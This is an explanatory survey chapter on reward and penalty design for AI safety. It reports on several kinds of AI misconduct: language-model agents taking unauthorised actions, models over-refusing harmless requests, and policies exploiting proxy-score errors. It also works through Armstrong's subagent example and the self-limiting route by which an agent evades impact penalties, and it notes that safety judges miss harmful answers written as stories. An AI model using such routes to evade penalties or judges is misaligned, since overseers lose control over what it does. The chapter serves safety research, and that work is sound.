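AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and earned more reward in two of them. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn, much as shaping rewards do. But the simple penalty protected the green cells better in two of the three tasks where little moved by itself, so that most departures from the starting state were the agent's doing. It broke down once cells began to appear at random, because the agent was then penalized for changes it didn't cause.

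Most of these results come from agents tested on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew, though they stayed below those of ordinary training. The agent's behavior was again sensitive to the penalty weight. The agent became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5, and at higher values it eventually stopped moving. AUP also limits only the finished policy, so the agent can still do damage while it learns.

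### An agent that builds another agent

None of these agents could build anything that acted by itself. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed learning general rules from patches, argued in 2020 that an agent's ability to do this would undermine many side-effect penalties. He used another gridworld as his example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

A robot receives a reward of 1 when any robot presses a blue button, discounted by a factor of γ for each turn this takes. A red button represents a power that the designers don't want the robot to have. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button, so a robot d squares away from it could obtain γ^d. The robot starts 8 squares from the red button. The baseline is inaction, and for now the penalty counts only gains over that baseline, so the robot is penalized whenever it comes closer than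 8 squares.

The robot can reach the blue button in 9 turns along a corridor that passes close to the red button, or in 28 turns along a winding corridor that stays clear of it. With γ = 0.95, reaching the blue button is worth 0.63 by the short corridor and 0.24 by the long one. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot takes the long corridor, as the designers intended.

But parts for a second robot lie nearby. The first robot can assemble this *subagent* and send it down the short corridor. At one point the subagent stands next to the red button and could press it on the next turn. The penalty doesn't reflect this, because it depends on what the first robot could achieve, and the first robot is still 8 squares away. If assembly takes 5 turns, the subagent presses the blue button after 14 turns in total, which is worth 0.49. Building the subagent beats taking the winding corridor as long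 as assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could shout "go south" and the subagent would obey, the first robot could have the red button pressed within a turn, and the penalty would apply. So it programs the subagent to do nothing until the first robot is clearly not trying to reach the red button. After that, the subagent may act much more freely. The first robot's own ability to reach the red button never changes while it builds the subagent, so it incurs no penalty.

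The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it without a second machine by limiting its own later options. In Armstrong's other example, a robot makes itself unable to turn while it walks. It can then walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can't reach the button. In the terms of the previous section, this is a nearest unblocked strategy for a penalty on power.

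### Which penalties survive

The first robot can still be penalized for what the subagent does. If the red button lay across the short corridor, the first robot could get it pressed just by waiting for the subagent to arrive. The auxiliary value would rise from 0.70 to 1 as the subagent approached, and the first robot would be penalized for the increase. So the penalty still discourages pressing the red button, but it no longer discourages getting into a position to press it.

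Under the inaction baseline, penalties on losses are harder to evade through a subagent. Armstrong considers a world with one set of legs, where the first robot starts 15 squares from the red button. If it gives the legs to an independent subagent, its own ability to reach the button falls from 0.46 to 0, and it is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the loss only by building a subagent that obeys it. Penalties based on facts about the world, rather than the agent's abilities, are also harder to evade, because they apply whether the agent or its subagent changes those facts.

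| What the penalty counts | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to facts about the world | Holds | Defeated |
| Losses of the agent's own abilities | Holds | Defeated |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Mostly defeated | Defeated |

Stepwise inaction does worst because an agent is never penalized for waiting, so once the subagent exists, its maker can wait forever without penalty, whatever the subagent does. Building the subagent need not incur a penalty either. If it is programmed to stand still for its first two turns, it can't interfere with any route its maker might take to the red button, so its maker's abilities stay the same.

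This counts against stepwise inaction, which the gridworld results favoured because it prevents both interference and offsetting. The inaction baseline resists subagents better, but it can reward an agent for breaking a vase that it has just rescued. Armstrong judges that subagents do more damage to AUP, which is meant to limit power, than to relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open.

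Nobody has trained an agent that uses a subagent to reduce its penalty. Armstrong worked this out by hand, with a single auxiliary reward. He accepts that many auxiliary rewards would impose many more constraints, but argues that a capable agent would also have many more actions to choose from, and that the subagent only has to make the penalty smaller than it would otherwise be.

### Replies to the subagent argument

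Building a powerful, independent machine is a large effect, so a good penalty should count it. Inaction rollouts might do this, because they compare a future in which the new machine operates unchecked with one in which nobody built it. A designer doesn't need to define a subagent to make that comparison.

Armstrong's answer depends on what the rollout assumes the agent will do. If it assumes a particular course of action, the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that course, and to act freely otherwise. The agent then does something else. This workaround fails if the rollout assumes inaction, because the agent really will be inactive and the subagent can't tell the imagined case from the real one. But from that point on, the agent is effectively under the inaction baseline, where penalties on gains mostly fail anyway.

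Designers could instead count the subagent's abilities along with the agent's, but they would have to define "subagent". Armstrong points out that a subagent could be as simple as a boulder that the agent sets rolling, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could have chosen to do. A penalty that counted everyone's abilities would also cover people, and might give the agent a reason to stop them from becoming more capable.

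Turner replied in 2020 with a different penalty, which drops the auxiliary goals and uses the agent's own task reward. He reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, so the penalty should measure exactly that. His final version is

λ × max{V(after acting) − V(after waiting), 0} / (V(now) − Q(wait))

where V is the most task reward the agent could expect to collect from a given state on, and Q(wait) is the most it could expect if it waited one step first. An agent might fool a measure of its ability to survive, or to press red buttons, while getting much better at its task. It can't hide an improvement at its task from a measure of how well it could do that task. The penalised score is also never higher than the task reward, so holding down the best attainable task reward also holds down what the agent can gain overall. In a test on the off-switch grid, an agent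 with the older, single-step penalty disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while an agent with the new one did so only at λ up to 0.125.

Armstrong found a way to avoid the penalty in this version too. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. Its maker programs it to make both of them wait one turn if it is finished on time, and to start work immediately if it is finished a turn late. Building on schedule and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected task reward, so continuing to build never counts as a gain. Once the subagent is running, its maker waits and incurs no penalty.

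Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the weakness comes from letting an agent restrict its own future actions. He expected a better design to fix it, as better designs had fixed earlier problems, but he took its persistence through so many changes as some evidence that it is hard to fix. Other researchers objected separately that an agent penalized only for getting better at its own task has no reason to avoid breaking a vase, so the new penalty no longer protects against the ordinary side effects that impact measures were invented to prevent.

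### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents now send email and edit files, and their side effects are more mundane. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or writing to someone the user hadn't intended. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and 8.4 percent otherwise. Models with similar success rates differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions, so task success is a poor measure of side effects.

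Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to such agents. They list three obstacles to using the original. It needs the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, it gives no method for choosing λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. In their version, a main model gives each available action a usefulness score U, and several weaker models, the overseers, give it scores q₁, q₂ and so on. The system picks the action with the highest

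U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step it adds η(loss − α) to λ, where α is the rate of harm the designers will accept and η is a step size. This resembles the Lagrangian method, except that the weight keeps adjusting while the system is in use. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over t + 1 steps, starting from λ = 0, is at most

α + (λ*/η + 1)/(t + 1)

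where λ* is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ* were 1 and η were 0.1, the second term would be 0.11 after 100 steps and about 0.001 after 10,000.

The method was tested on text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

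| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method kept violations close to the chosen rate, and at the loosest target it did not reduce reward. But it gives up much of what made side-effect penalties attractive. Each overseer looked for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness, and other model calls counted violations from the benchmark's list. The default was the action with the fewest violations. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the penalty catches a harm that nobody listed. The penalty also applies to any difference from the default, so it penalizes an action that the overseers consider better than the default as much as one they consider worse by the same amount. Overman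 and Bayati add that a method that controls a long-run rate is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that a side-effect penalty made language-model agents do less harm when they helped one another, but also made them help less.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes other recent work that attaches information about side effects to the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools, lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, though these labels are only hints. A system called POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse, applying the intuition behind relative reachability to one tool call at a time. Designers can also train a model to ask for confirmation before it uses a risky tool. But a model trained without the labels tied this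 habit to particular tool names, and lost much of it when given new tools.

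## Combining helpfulness and safety in language-model training

A language model that talks to the public should answer as helpfully as it can without helping anyone do harm. During training, developers often score its answers separately for helpfulness and safety, and must then combine the scores into one reward. They can add the scores, make one a condition for the other (a *gate*), or put a limit on average harm. The safety score usually comes from a *safety judge*, either a network trained to spot harmful text or a general language model with written instructions.

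### One request under a sum and a gate

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a question whose full answer would be dangerous. The language model can respond with full instructions, a general overview or a refusal. A helpfulness model scores each response h from 0 to 1, and a safety judge gives s = 1 if it rates the response safe and s = 0 if not. The summed objective is h − λ(1 − s), where λ is the penalty for an unsafe response, and the gated objective is h × s.

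| Answer | h | s | Sum with λ = 0.3 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, full instructions score higher than the overview because they are 0.4 more helpful and the penalty is only 0.3. Under the gate, they score zero however helpful they are. Since h never exceeds 1 here, a λ of 1 would also keep every unsafe answer at zero or below, but the gate does this without anyone needing to know the maximum helpfulness score.

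With the gate, a single answer can't make up for crossing the line by being more helpful, but training maximises the average reward, so it can still favour risky answers. Suppose a more detailed overview has h = 1 and a 20 percent chance of crossing the line. Its average reward is 0.8, higher than the 0.6 for the overview that is certain to be safe.

Both formulas also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses the danger because the model has written the instructions as a short story, both formulas give the answer the full 1.0. They differ when the judge wrongly marks a full answer to a harmless question as unsafe. The sum still gives that answer 0.7, well above the refusal, because λ limits how much a wrong verdict can lower the score. The gate has no such limit and gives the answer 0, so training favours refusing.

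### A sum for tool-using agents

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, use a sum to train small agents that plan, call software tools, and either act or refuse. The reward for a complete run is

alignment + format − length.

The format score, from 0 to 2, rewards the required layout. The length penalty is zero for a turn of up to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grows by 1 for every further 400. The formula subtracts only this length penalty, so harm counts only in the alignment score. For that score, the agent attempts each task four times, and a language model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so its alignment score ranges from 0 to 3.

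An attempt can still make up for being less safe by being shorter. A well-formatted attempt that wins all three comparisons but takes one turn of 1,200 tokens scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. A well-formatted attempt that wins only one comparison in a turn of 400 tokens also scores 1 + 2 = 3. The alignment score also only compares attempts with each other. Four attempts always share six points, so the least harmful of four harmful attempts can still get the full 3.

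Agarwal and colleagues designed their method around an explicit safety check before risky actions, but one of their three models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, almost stopped making it. After training, the model ran the check on 0.1 percent of turns in the AgentHarm test. The researchers attribute this to its rigid style of reasoning. The reward may also have contributed, since a check adds tokens and isn't rewarded by itself. The model's harm score hardly changed, from 0.09 before training to 0.08 after.

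A small penalty can make a model abandon a behaviour it was meant to use selectively. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up safety rules in an external document when a request seems doubtful. To make the model more selective, they subtracted 0.1 from its reward for each look-up on a sensitive but harmless request. In fewer than 50 training steps, it stopped looking up rules for such requests.

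Another weakness of weighted sums is that a training step can miss a direction that would improve both objectives, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers. Helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and safety improves fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the combined step is (0.68, 0.16), which makes safety worse, although a step of (0.4, 0.8) would improve both.

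Chen and colleagues correct each training step towards such a direction and report better trade-offs on three families of models. They also prove that, under standard conditions, training settles only at points where small steps no longer improve the original weighted sum. The correction changes how training reaches those points, so it can't fix a sum that rewards the wrong thing.

### A gate on the answer itself

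OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and to refuse if it wasn't. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong when a request could serve a good or a bad purpose. o3 gave full technical details when asked about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

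Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request. The reward is h × s, as in the invented example, except that s can take any value from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The model earns credit for helpfulness by doing what the user asked, but also by offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal well. When the full answer would score badly on safety, the model can still earn a good reward by helping in another way.

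When s is between 0 and 1, greater helpfulness can still make up for lower safety, because the reward drops to zero regardless of helpfulness only when s is 0. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns 0.7, more than a completely safe answer with h = 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on the new reward was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others overall, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests were more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Its remaining violations also tended to be less severe.

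People then compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30 percent. This is better evidence than most studies of these rewards offer, because the people weren't given the automatic judge's instructions.

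### Gates on something else

A formula with multipliers doesn't necessarily put the gate on harm. Wang and colleagues' reward is

P_h × P_f × (R_s + R_c − P_r).

The first multiplier, P_h, is zero if the model invents safety rules and pretends to have looked them up. The second, P_f, penalises faulty formatting. The brackets contain the sum of a safety reward and a reward for answering, minus 0.4 for each badly formed look-up.

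For a harmful request, a safe answer earns 1.5, an unsafe one earns 0, and complying adds nothing. For a sensitive but harmless request, the model earns 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for answering. As the reward is written, an answer to such a request that the judge calls unsafe would still earn 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal. The multipliers prevent the model from faking its use of the rules, but the terms in brackets still trade safety against helpfulness.

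*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) gates the reward on a short plan that the model writes before it answers. In the plan, the model labels the request as harmless, as an attempt to get harmful help, or as an attempt to extract hidden instructions, and states whether it will answer. A safe answer earns a bonus of 2 if the plan is correct and loses 0.5 if the plan is wrong. This is meant to stop the model from earning easy reward by refusing requests it hasn't understood.

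They compared this gate with a weighted sum of the same ingredients, on the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same data.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Worked examples only | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Examples, then weighted sum | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Examples, then gate | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The gate did better than the sum on both needless refusals and harmful requests. Across six variants with different constants, it did better on needless refusals in all six and on harmful requests in five. The gate's figures are averages of three runs, and the sum has no reported spread between runs.

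However, the printed constants don't match the stated design. Jampani and colleagues say they wanted a safe answer with a wrong plan to rank above an unreadable plan, and an unreadable plan above unsafe behaviour. But the formula gives −0.5 to a safe answer with a wrong plan, and 0 to both an unreadable plan and an unsafe answer with a wrong plan. The full reward adds weighted scores for safety, leakage, planning, usefulness and format, which may restore the intended order. The experiment therefore compares a plain sum with a sum plus a gated bonus.

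### A limit on average harm

The third form began with *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains a reward model on people's judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgments of harm. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as treating safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint, so training adjusts the weight on cost to keep average cost within a limit. According to Jampani and colleagues, SACPO, a 2024 method that handles the constraint in steps, improved the small model Alpaca-7B on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

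In the invented example, suppose the designers allow 5 percent of answers to be unsafe. The most helpful permitted policy gives full instructions 5 percent of the time and the overview otherwise, for an average helpfulness of 0.62. A gate with a correct judge would rule out the full instructions every time. When the model handles many subjects, the limit also does not control which subjects the unsafe answers are about. Training could concentrate all the unsafe answers in the subject where harmful answers are most helpful, which might be the most dangerous one.

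### Over-refusal

*Over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests, is the most commonly measured drawback of giving safety a large weight in the training objective. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one safety-trained model refused to say how to beat one's wife at checkers, after reasoning that the question might count as harassment.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to maximize safety alone, with a reward of 1 when the report's own judge, Qwen3Guard, rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. It then describes training with a hybrid reward, a helpfulness score capped at −5 for a refusal and at −10 for anything unsafe. The figures below are for the model without extended reasoning. Two judges not used in training rated the answers.

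| Reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the report doesn't say which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the safety-only model must have refused at least 64 percent of the harmless prompts.

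The hybrid reward nearly eliminated refusals, partly because refusing earns such a low reward. If an answer has a helpfulness score of 2, answering has a higher average reward than refusing unless the judge is more than 58 percent likely to label the answer unsafe. A safe answer earns more than a refusal or a risky answer, and the model apparently learned to give safe answers most of the time.

Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B show how quickly over-refusal can rise and how far training can reduce it. The middle column shows the average across five sets of harmless requests, including OR-Bench-Hard, which also appears separately.

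| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe on harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Refused on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 68.9% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 40.9% |
| Rule look-up, before training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| Rule look-up, after training | 99.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

On these averages, the trained model is both safer and less prone to over-refusal than the default model. But its sensitive training questions came from the same OR-Bench collection as the hardest test. On the other four sets, the trained model refused 4.1 percent on average and the default model 2.6 percent, so the extra safety still came with slightly more over-refusal.

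For agents, the trade-off between helpfulness and safety depends on how the model behaves before training. Agarwal and colleagues used AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. Their training cut Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks from 43 to 19 percent, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's refusals of harmless tasks from 13 to 23 percent.

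They also gave GPT-5 the safety check and a way to refuse, without training it. Its harm score fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but it refused 24 percent of the harmless tasks. This refusal rate is much higher than the 2 percent in *AUDITPLAN*, whose harmless prompts came from a set of general conversations. An over-refusal rate is hard to interpret unless you know how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

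### The judge's own errors

A safety judge is a proxy, and some judges are very crude. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and penalizes it for refusing harmless ones. A program detects refusals by comparing the answer with a list of set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". It could miss a refusal worded differently, so the model could avoid the penalty for refusing a harmless request or lose the reward for refusing a harmful one.

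Trained judges are more flexible, but they still make many mistakes. The standard measure, F1, combines the share of a judge's alarms that are correct with the share of harmful content it catches, and a perfect score is 100. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which supplied the rewards in the experiment above, scored between about 70 and 93 on seven tests of model responses when it treated controversial cases as unsafe.

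Part of a safety judge's error comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. Qwen3Guard scored 90.8 on the Aegis test and 69.5 on ToxicChat when it classified controversial requests as unsafe, but 76.3 and 82.8 when it classified them as safe. A developer who uses such a judge as a gate therefore also adopts its classification of controversial requests.

It is harder to tell how much training exploits these errors. Because of this risk, Qwen3Guard leaves its own judge out of the evaluation and uses two outside judges. One rated 1.9 percent of the hybrid model's answers unsafe, and the other 13.5 percent. This gap isn't clear evidence of exploitation, because it was even wider before training, but it shows that a result like "98 percent safe" can depend heavily on the judge. The two judges agreed about the safety-only model, presumably because refusals are easy to judge.

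Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used Qwen3Guard both to reward their models and to evaluate them. Their 99 percent could therefore include unsafe answers that Qwen3Guard misclassifies as safe, and their tests can't distinguish these from safe answers.

Training can also make a safety classifier less accurate. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a model that labels requests harmful or harmless and explains its verdict, trained on a reward from another language model. When the harmless examples in this stage of training resembled those in an earlier stage, the model earned almost perfect reward but became less accurate on harmless cases in testing. The likely cause is memorisation rather than finding answers that the reward model overrates, but neither problem shows up in the training reward.

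None of this measures how reliable a safety judge remains as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues measured this for a general reward model and found that real quality eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. The Qwen3Guard comparison with outside judges covers only the models before and after training, so it can't show whether longer training would have led to the same divergence.

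### From single answers to long tasks

Most of these results concern one request and one answer. Jampani and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks and make no claim about attackers who adapt over several turns. When an agent acts in many steps, the timing of a refusal also matters. Two runs can end in the same state even though one agent refused at once and the other opened private files before stopping. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare whole runs in pairs. When they scored each run separately instead, Qwen2.5-7B refused 79 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 87 percent under pairwise comparison, and did worse on the harmless tasks it attempted.

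A gate on a whole run has the same flaw as the unreachability measure of side effects. Once one recorded harm has reduced the reward to zero, the agent has no reason to avoid a second. With a sum, each new harm lowers the reward further. Designers could instead apply a gate at each step, but an agent might then accept one bad step to get more reward on later steps.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm at each step and the steps are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once in 1,000 steps. A benchmark of a few hundred short tasks could easily miss a rate that low. In practice, steps are not independent, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

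Benchmark designers also decide in advance which tasks are harmful and what the judge sees, whereas an agent that works for days may be able to change what gets recorded or find a harmful plan that no test included. Good results on AgentHarm are evidence that training changed how a model responds to recognisable harmful tasks, but much weaker evidence about an agent with the time and skill to look for the judge's errors.

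## Putting less pressure on a flawed objective

A system can exploit the errors in a score only if it searches hard enough to find them and treats the score as an exact measure of what its designers want. Designers who can't remove every error can limit how strongly the system optimises the score, or have it treat the score as uncertain evidence about what they want.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

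Suppose the designers already have a policy they trust, such as one that imitates careful warehouse workers. They can subtract a second penalty for how far the new policy departs from it. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. If the trusted policy picks plan x with probability q(x) and the new policy picks it with probability p(x), the divergence is

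Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

with the sum taken over all plans. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often picks plans that the trusted policy almost never picks. The system then maximises

expected score − β × KL divergence

where β is the weight of this *KL penalty*. Developers commonly use one when they train a language model against a reward model, and the trusted policy is the language model as it was before that training. Unlike the safety penalty P, a KL penalty needs no record of harm. It discourages every departure from the trusted policy, including improvements.

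The best policy under this objective gives each plan its trusted probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Marklund and colleagues prove this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the policy's divergence from that solution. A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so no other policy does as well.

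The warehouse robot's three plans show what β does. At λ = 2, plans A, B and C score 6, 4 and 9, but their true values are 6, 4 and 3. In this example, the trusted policy picks them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. At β = 2, the multipliers are about 20, 7.4 and 90, which gives the table row just below the trusted policy's.

| Policy | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average score | Average true value |
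|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 70% | 29% | 1% | 5.45 | 5.39 |
| β = 2 | 82% | 13% | 5% | 5.91 | 5.59 |
| β = 1 | 74% | 4% | 21% | 6.56 | 5.28 |
| β = 0.5 | 15% | 0.1% | 85% | 8.55 | 3.44 |

At first the robot gains mainly by giving up plan B for plan A, which the owners also prefer. With a smaller β, it gives up plan A for plan C, which they like less. The average score rises all the way down the table, so the turning point can't be detected from the score. Gao and colleagues saw results improve and then worsen in the same way when they optimised language models against a reward model.

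Making the exploit a hundred times rarer in the trusted policy only lets the designers halve β. Plan C overtakes plan A once β falls below about 0.71. If the trusted policy picked plan C once in 10,000 shifts instead of once in 100, the threshold would be about 0.34. If the trusted policy never picked plan C, the system wouldn't pick it at any β, but it also wouldn't pick any good plan that the trusted policy never picks.

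### Why a little optimisation can help

A small amount of optimisation, starting from the trusted policy, raises true value if higher-scoring plans tend to have higher true value among the plans that policy picks. As 1/β rises from zero, average true value at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance of score and true value under the trusted policy. For the robot this covariance is 0.73, so a little optimisation helps. If the trusted policy picked the three plans equally often, the covariance would be −1.11, and even the slightest optimisation would do harm. The trusted policy therefore has to pick exploits rarely enough that a higher score still means higher true value on average.

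Theorem 3 of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises its proxy only weakly, whereas the paper's bound on information applies to a capable agent that maximises its proxy. The theorem compares the weak optimiser with a trusted policy, which picks at random among the policies that would do best on average given no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. If some of these policies may turn out to be truly better than others, then for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some level of optimisation beat the trusted policy on average.

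The proof builds the proxy by adding random noise to a fraction of the true reward small enough to keep the information within the budget. The noise is independent of the true reward, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays positive.

The theorem shows that a useful proxy exists, but not that the designers' proxy is one. It also gives no minimum for the gain, which could be tiny, and no way to find the right β. In the warehouse, β = 2 is almost exactly the best choice, but finding that out requires the true values. In practice, designers would have to check samples of behaviour by some means other than the score.

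Stopping training early is another way to limit optimisation, but designers still face the same problem of knowing when to stop. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that any such limit also reduces how much good a system can do.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail more completely if the score is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), with t > 0, as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores under the trusted policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the trusted policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

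The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the new policy raises the chance of a score above t to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the old one. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. The new policy's divergence from the old one depends on how rare such scores were before. In the following invented example, a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in the light-tailed case.

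| t | New chance of a score above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the trusted policy on all but one run in 100,000. If true value is light-tailed, this policy is worth almost exactly as much as the trusted one, despite its far higher score. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing of value, which is much milder than a disaster.

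The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Some common practices could make them more likely. For example, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. If the errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues expect a policy at that target to keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, while the quality of its ordinary answers declines.

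Light-tailed errors are safer, but only if they are independent of true value. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Without independence, this result can fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is unbiased at every level of quality but noisy for ordinary answers and exact for exceptional ones. Demanding ever higher scores then selects ordinary answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so true quality stops improving.

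They also examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model rated highly. A policy that produced the best text they found on 1 percent of its runs would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. A heavy-tailed exploit would instead gain a large reward at a small divergence. But they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

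If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails probably don't explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent of true value. The errors in the warehouse example aren't independent of it either, since the score overrates plan C, the worst plan, by 6 points.

Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can create a new misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses beyond the cap. Capping a safety penalty would have a similar effect, since the penalty for a disaster would then be no larger than the penalty for a moderate accident.

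### Quantilizers

A KL penalty depends on how large the scores are, so one wildly inflated score can dominate it. Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative that uses only the order of the scores. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

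A *quantilizer* ranks the trusted policy's choices by score, keeps the top fraction q of them, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 0.1, the top tenth of the warehouse policy's choices contains the 1 percent that are plan C and another 9 percent that are plan A. The robot therefore picks plan C a tenth of the time and plan A otherwise, which gives an average true value of 5.7. With q = 0.5, the average is 5.94. With q = 0.01, the robot always picks plan C, and the average is 3.

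A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. So if the trusted policy causes a disaster on one shift in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one on at most ten shifts in a million, however wrong the score is. If a bug raised plan C's score from 9 to 9 million, the quantilizer would behave as before, but under a KL penalty with β = 2 the robot would pick plan C practically every time.

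The guarantee applies to whole plans. If the robot instead chose each of ten actions this way, with q = 0.1, a particular sequence could become ten billion times as likely. The trusted policy also has to be safe enough that its risks remain acceptable after growing by a factor of 1/q.

In return, designers give up plans that the trusted policy would hardly ever produce. Picking from the top thousandth is roughly as selective as taking the best of a thousand attempts. This may be enough to improve on a competent worker, but probably not to discover a cure that no one would find in a thousand tries.

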